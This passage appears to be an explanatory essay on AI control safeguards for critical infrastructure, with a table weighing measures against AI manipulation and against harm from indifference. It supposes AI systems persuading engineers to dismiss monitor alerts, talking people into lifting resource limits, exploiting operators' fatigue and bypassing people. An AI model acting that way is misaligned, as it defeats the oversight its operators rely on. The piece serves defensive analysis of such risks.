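AISI warns that as AI takes on important decisions in critical infrastructure, new weaknesses arise, such as operators relying on incorrect outputs. A power station could measure its dependence on AI by switching the AI off for a day each month and having the staff run everything. If they couldn't manage, the owner would know that switching the AI off was no longer a usable safeguard. The exercise would also keep the operators in practice. But it would cost money, so a station that did it voluntarily might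 lose business to one that didn't. Regulators would probably have to require it of all stations.

### Safeguards that work against both dangers

| Measure | Against manipulation | Against harm from indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tests and limits on private contact | Useful | Almost no use |
| Separate reviewers and independent checks | Useful | Useful only while the system still needs approval |
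| Limits on land use and waste heat | Little use | Useful while people can enforce them |
| Limits on the computers, power and robots a system controls | Useful, unless the system persuades someone to lift them | Useful while people can enforce them |
| Monitoring of internal activity | Useful if the software can recognise manipulation | Useful if the software can recognise plans to bypass people |
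| Staff who can work without the system | Useful, because they can judge its advice | Useful, because they can switch it off |
| Training that makes a system care about people | Useful if it lasts | Useful if it lasts |

Measures that work against both dangers are the best choice for anyone who doesn't know which to expect. But several of them still depend on a person. If a monitor sends its alert to an engineer, for example, a persuasive system may be able to convince the engineer to dismiss it. Persuasion would be much harder to use against an alarm that stops the system automatically and requires several people to restart it. But false alarms would also stop the system, which could be dangerous if a hospital depended on it.

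Some safeguards against manipulation make it easier for an AI to ignore people, and vice versa. A company worried that a system will manipulate its operators could replace them with software that approves requests by fixed rules. The system could no longer exploit the operators' ambition or fatigue, but it would also need fewer people, and the company would lose staff who could do the work without it. Hiring more human reviewers keeps people skilled and necessary, but gives the system more people to manipulate.
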